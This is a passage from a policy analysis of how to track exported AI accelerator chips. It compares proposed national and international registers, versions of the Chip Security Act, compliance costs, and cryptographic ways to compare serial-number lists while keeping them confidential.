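In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called tracking requirements of this kind "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that "of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this. But it already makes some foreign cloud companies prove where their GPUs are, so the association's doubts about feasibility now look weak for GPUs that are installed and connected.

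A seller's list also goes out of date at the first resale unless the buyer reports it, and the seller has to act against a paying customer whenever it discloses a problem.

### A national register

Under the 2023 proposal, BIS would run a central register, and owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks BIS would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to submit those chips for inspection at short notice, perhaps by mailing them to a US commercial office abroad.

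Fist and Grunewald calculated that if smugglers had taken 10,000 of 1 million exported chips, 229 random inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. Maintaining that chance in every six-month period would take about 460 inspections a year, or roughly 5,000 if 10 million chips had been exported.

The program looks much more expensive if it has to detect smaller losses. Finding one of 1,000 missing chips among 10 million, with the same 90% chance every six months, would take about 46,000 inspections a year, and the program as designed could handle 30,000. Large-scale smuggling would be much easier to detect. If there were 3 million registered chips abroad and 140,000 of them had gone to China (CNAS's median estimate for 2024), a random sample of 63 would have a 95% chance of including one. Getting a complete list of chips would be harder than inspecting enough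 of them.

The 2025 report offers a leaner version, with draft text for a new section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) modeled on an existing reporting rule for thermal cameras. Its main terms are:

- The owner before the transfer must report any change of owner or address that involves a foreign company or location, if it covers more than 100 items in three months.
- The report lists each item's serial number, product name and classification, whether it is lost, the new owner, whoever runs the new location, and the dates.
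- It is due by the end of the month after the transfer.

Moving a server between two of a company's buildings would count as a change of location if the buildings had different addresses. Leasing the server to someone else wouldn't count as a change of owner.

The threshold seems too high. The draft covers classification 4A090, which is for computers, so a server with eight GPUs arguably counts as one item. An owner could then move 100 servers every three months, or 3,200 accelerators a year, without reporting any. Press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest a typical seller of smuggled GPUs in China handled about 200 a year, which would fit in 25 servers. Replacement modules shipped on their own have a different classification, so the rule would not cover them either. Counting chips instead of items, with a threshold of perhaps 16, would fix most of these problems.

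The deadline also allows a long delay. A transfer on April 25, 2025, when servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly on their way to China, wouldn't have had to appear in a report until May 31.

Even so, a late report would be useful because a smuggler would have to lie in it or break the law by not filing it. In the Gigabyte case, BIS could have asked to see the rack if the Malaysian customer had reported no sale, or questioned the buyer if the customer had named one.

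### An international register

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, suggested an international register to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The register would show how much computing power each country and company had. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty is much stricter because it aims to stop the development of superintelligence, not to enforce export controls. It would collect past sales records and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities that an international body could monitor. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how governments that distrust each other could check compliance with AI agreements.

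An international register could include the country where smuggled hardware ends up. BIS can list a rack as delivered to Malaysia, but if the rack is then smuggled to Shanghai, BIS has no access to the inventory there. A treaty would require China to declare the rack to an international body, which could immediately match its serial number to the Malaysian delivery. Leaving the rack out would violate the treaty.

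China has no reason to join a register meant to enforce American limits on its accelerator purchases, but it might join one that enforced equal limits on every country's AI development. An international register is therefore a poor tool for enforcing current export controls. A national register could still supply data to an international one later if both used the same identifiers and fields.

### The Chip Security Act

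The Chip Security Act is the main US bill on tracking accelerators. Rep. Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) introduced the House version in May 2025, and Sen. Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) sponsors it in the Senate. The text has changed a great deal. The table compares the *Chip Security Act* as introduced with Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version filed in June for the annual defense bill.

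| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security measure | Location verification on every covered chip before export | Any measure the Commerce Department accepts, such as site audits, inventories, attestations by trusted companies or location signals |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Duty to report diversion | License holders must promptly report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The final rule "may include" a duty to report when a check can't confirm that a chip is outside a destination of concern |
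| Government record | Commerce may record each product's location and end user, using data from license holders | The same, using data from anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security |
| Main limits | Covers only listed chips and products that contain them | Doesn't apply inside the United States; Commerce may waive it to protect competitiveness |

The reporting duty has become weaker. Under the first version, a seller with a license for Malaysia would have had to report credible information that a rack had moved to Thailand. The June version mainly covers countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds, so a rack in Thailand might never trigger a report, even if it was on its way to China.

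Commerce's power to collect records has become stronger, and the department could demand data from server makers, distributors and security companies as well as license holders. Since it could also record each product's location and end user, it would have enough legal authority to keep the kind of register that CNAS proposed. But the text says only that Commerce "may" keep such a record, so it could become law without a register being created.

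Audits and inventories would count as security measures too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, and that Commerce could choose another measure instead. An operator that knows the date of an audit can borrow hardware for it. Commerce could fix this by providing for surprise visits in its regulations, since "periodic" does not rule them out.

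The regulations would also have to allow for the modules that are normally out of service at any large site. The June version gives owners a "reasonable time" to resolve a failed check before they must report it, but doesn't define the term. A limit of a few days would overwhelm BIS with reports about broken servers, while six months would give smugglers plenty of time.

In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42–0 to send it to the full House, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July, senators planned to add it to their defense bill along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, according to *Tech* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. The last lawmaker whose approval was needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed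 on December 3, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, though the final text may differ from the June version.

If the June deadlines remain in the bill and the president signs it on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to recommend security measures by July 29, 2027, propose regulations by September 27 and finish them by the end of that year. The requirement might never cover accelerators exported in the meantime, since it applies to products that someone exports, reexports or transfers.

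The Senate has also passed a bill to reward people who report export violations. The House received it on May 21, 2026, and was holding it without sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket. The 2025 CNAS report recommends rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalty. For the $300 million penalty that BIS imposed on the disk maker Seagate in 2023, the reward would be $30 million to $90 million. A warehouse worker who saw the dummy servers in the Super Micro case could have given BIS more information than any register.

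### What reporting would cost

Filing the reports should cost operators little, though they could reasonably object to more paperwork. In notices published with its recent rules, BIS has estimated that a license application takes about half an hour and an electronic export filing about three minutes. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s replaces 200 modules a year and reports each one separately. The reports would take 100 hours at half an hour each, or 10 hours at three minutes each. At an assumed $75 an hour, 100 hours would cost $7,500, or about 0.003% of the hardware's resale value of about $259 million.

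The first inventory takes longer. Scanning every label at the site would cost about $12,500 at a minute per label, although software could read most of the numbers much faster.

Explaining discrepancies would probably cost more than reporting. In the earlier example of a site with about 15,000 modules, the first comparison left 112 to explain. If each took a day to investigate, that would be nearly 900 hours, or $67,000. The cost is small compared with the price of the hardware, but it falls mostly on operators with bad records, including honest ones.

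Small companies have a stronger complaint, because a business with one server would need to learn the same rules as a cloud company. Fist and Grunewald suggested in 2023 that purchases of eight or fewer chips could be exempt from inspection as long as that part of the market stayed small. Such an exemption would encourage smugglers to split their orders, so BIS would need to add up purchases by related companies.

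The 2023 proposal estimated that a pilot would cost the government under $1 million and that the full program would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections or $11.8 million for 5,000. The cost hardly changes with the number of inspections because $9.9 million of it pays for 33 staff. The $10.9 million would be about 9% of the $122 million that BIS's enforcement division recently received. The estimate leaves out some costs to owners, such as the work of removing a GPU from a running server.

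### Keeping the lists confidential

A leaked register would interest rivals as well as thieves, because it would show how fast a company was expanding and where. The draft rule in the 2025 CNAS report would have owners email spreadsheets to a BIS address. That is hard to justify for data this sensitive, and the confidentiality rules BIS must follow wouldn't stop a hacker.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that sellers could hold the location data. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and the government would get no live feed. That would be true of a minimal version, but it is hard to reconcile with Commerce's power to record the location and user of every product.

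The objection that location features could help attackers has also come up in the debate over the bill, notably in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that back doors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers. The worry about kill switches had some basis. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* reported that Foster had planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The June 2026 text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't clearly forbid one either. Site audits and serial number lists avoid this problem because they add nothing to the chip.

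Cryptography can reduce the risk to the lists. The obvious idea is for the seller and the operator to each hash their serial numbers, then exchange the hashes and compare them. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can run the function backward to recover the text.

This fails because serial numbers are easy to guess. If they have 13 digits, there are 10 trillion possibilities, and a GPU that computes 10 billion hashes a second can try them all in about 17 minutes. Anyone who received the hashes could recover the whole list. Serial numbers that run in sequence or include a production date would take even less time to guess. Mixing in a secret key that only the seller and operator know would keep outsiders from guessing, but the two companies could still uncover each other's lists.

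A *commitment* solves part of the problem. The operator adds a long, secret random number to each serial number before hashing it, so guessing no longer works. It then keeps hashing the results together in pairs until one fingerprint is left for the whole list, and sends that to the inspector. Later, the inspector picks an entry at random. The operator reveals that entry's serial number and random number and, for a list of 10,000, at most 14 other hashes. The inspector uses these to recompute the fingerprint, which won't match if the operator has changed the list.

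An operator could send BIS a cryptographic fingerprint of its inventory every night at almost no cost. BIS would learn nothing about the hardware from it, but if the operator changed March's inventory in June, the records would no longer match the fingerprint sent in March. This would fix the main flaw in letting operators keep their own records.

The companies can compare two complete lists using *private set intersection*, which finds the entries that appear in both.

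1. The seller and the operator agree on a public way to turn each serial number into a large number. The seller picks a secret power *a*, and the operator picks a secret power *b*.
2. The seller raises each of its numbers to the power *a*, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, and sends the results.
3. The operator raises these results to the power *b* in the same way and returns them. It also sends its own numbers raised to the power *b*.
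4. The seller raises the operator's numbers to the power *a*. Any serial number on both lists has now gone through both powers, and since their order makes no difference, the two results are equal.

This example uses the prime 23, which is far too small for real use. Suppose module 101 becomes the number 5, *a* is 3 and *b* is 7. On the seller's side, 5³ divided by 23 leaves a remainder of 10, and 10⁷ leaves 14. On the operator's side, 5⁷ leaves 17, and 17³ also leaves 14. With a suitable prime of several hundred digits, neither company could feasibly work out the other's secret power or test guesses against the values it receives.

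For the invented server in Malaysia, the seller would enter modules 101 to 108, and the operator would enter 101 to 106, 231 and 232. The seller would learn that 107 and 108 had no match and that the operator had two modules the seller couldn't identify. If the operator shuffled the results before returning them, the seller would learn only that six modules matched. An export investigation needs the unshuffled results, but the shuffled ones might satisfy a company that doesn't want to reveal which modules it has.

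Neither method stops people from lying. An operator could copy 107 and 108 from the invoice into its list and get a perfect match. A seller could pad its list with guesses to find out what else the operator owned. The operator should therefore commit to its list first and let an inspector check a random sample of the hardware, and the seller should use only serial numbers from signed sales records. It would often be simpler to give both lists to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Private matching makes most sense where the parties can't agree on an auditor, such as rival governments, or competing cloud companies that want to know whether they have both listed the same module.

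### Foreign owners

Many of the owners would be foreign companies with no staff or property in the United States. Grunewald and Fist argue that such a company would still violate the EAR if it failed to report, and that BIS could then put it on the Entity List and advise NVIDIA to stop supplying it. Like the existing record-keeping duties, that threat would have little effect on a shell company.

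Local law can reach people that BIS can't. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Anyone shipping an unlisted item that they know or reasonably suspect will be misused must also notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The Malaysian customer that received Gigabyte's rack in late 2025 would have needed a permit to send it abroad, so Malaysia could prosecute an unlicensed export under its own law. But the rule doesn't create a list of the accelerators inside the country, so officials still have to notice that one has left.

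Other governments have done less to help track accelerators. Singapore has relied on fraud charges. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need permission to supply them, but a smuggler would not name either company on an order. The European Union requires exporters of controlled dual-use goods to keep records for five years, including the description, quantity and consignee. Like the United States, it has no general requirement to include serial numbers.

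Malaysia would be a good place for a second register because so much hardware passes through it. If Taiwan reported each server's serial number on export and Malaysia recorded it on arrival, the two governments could compare their lists without asking the owner anything. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald recommended that the United States encourage nine Asian and Gulf countries, including Malaysia, to run their own end-user checks, perhaps in return for trade benefits.

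### Lost sales

Some industry groups fear that tracking would push foreign customers toward other suppliers, such as Huawei. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that a group of companies supporting the Chip Security Act rejected this argument in a June 2026 letter. Supporters argue that verification would increase exports. BIS could approve sales to Malaysia or Indonesia more readily if it could tell that the chips had stayed there.

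This makes some sense, given the new license requirement for both countries. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes making the exchange explicit by placing lighter restrictions on chips with security features. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend where it could relax controls in this way, but customers would have no guarantee of relief. A data center in Johor that accepts tracking in 2027 might still wait months for a license.

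For now, the risk of losing many sales seems small. With B200s reselling above their launch price, few customers would give up NVIDIA's chips to avoid sending a monthly spreadsheet. The risk could grow if Huawei's chips improved. Commerce could then waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

### Unregistered sites

A smuggler can avoid any register of data centers by sending the hardware to a building that isn't on it. A register of accelerators is harder to avoid because each entry begins at the factory or the first sale. If a module is in an unregistered building, its entry still gives its last known owner, and BIS can ask that owner where the module is.

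The register works only if it covers the first sale, and the current proposals leave out sales inside the United States. The June text exempts products in the country, and the 2025 draft rule applies only when a foreign company or location is involved. In Operation Gatekeeper, the GPUs allegedly went to American warehouses first, so neither proposal would have required anyone to record the original sale. The smugglers would have had to report the export, but they were already using false export papers.

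Extending the register to American buyers would close this gap, but it would also cover the largest data centers in the world, most of which will never export anything. A narrower rule could require sellers to record the buyer and serial numbers for every domestic sale and keep those records for the life of the hardware, without sending them to the government. If a module later turned up in Shenzhen, BIS could at least find out who first bought it.
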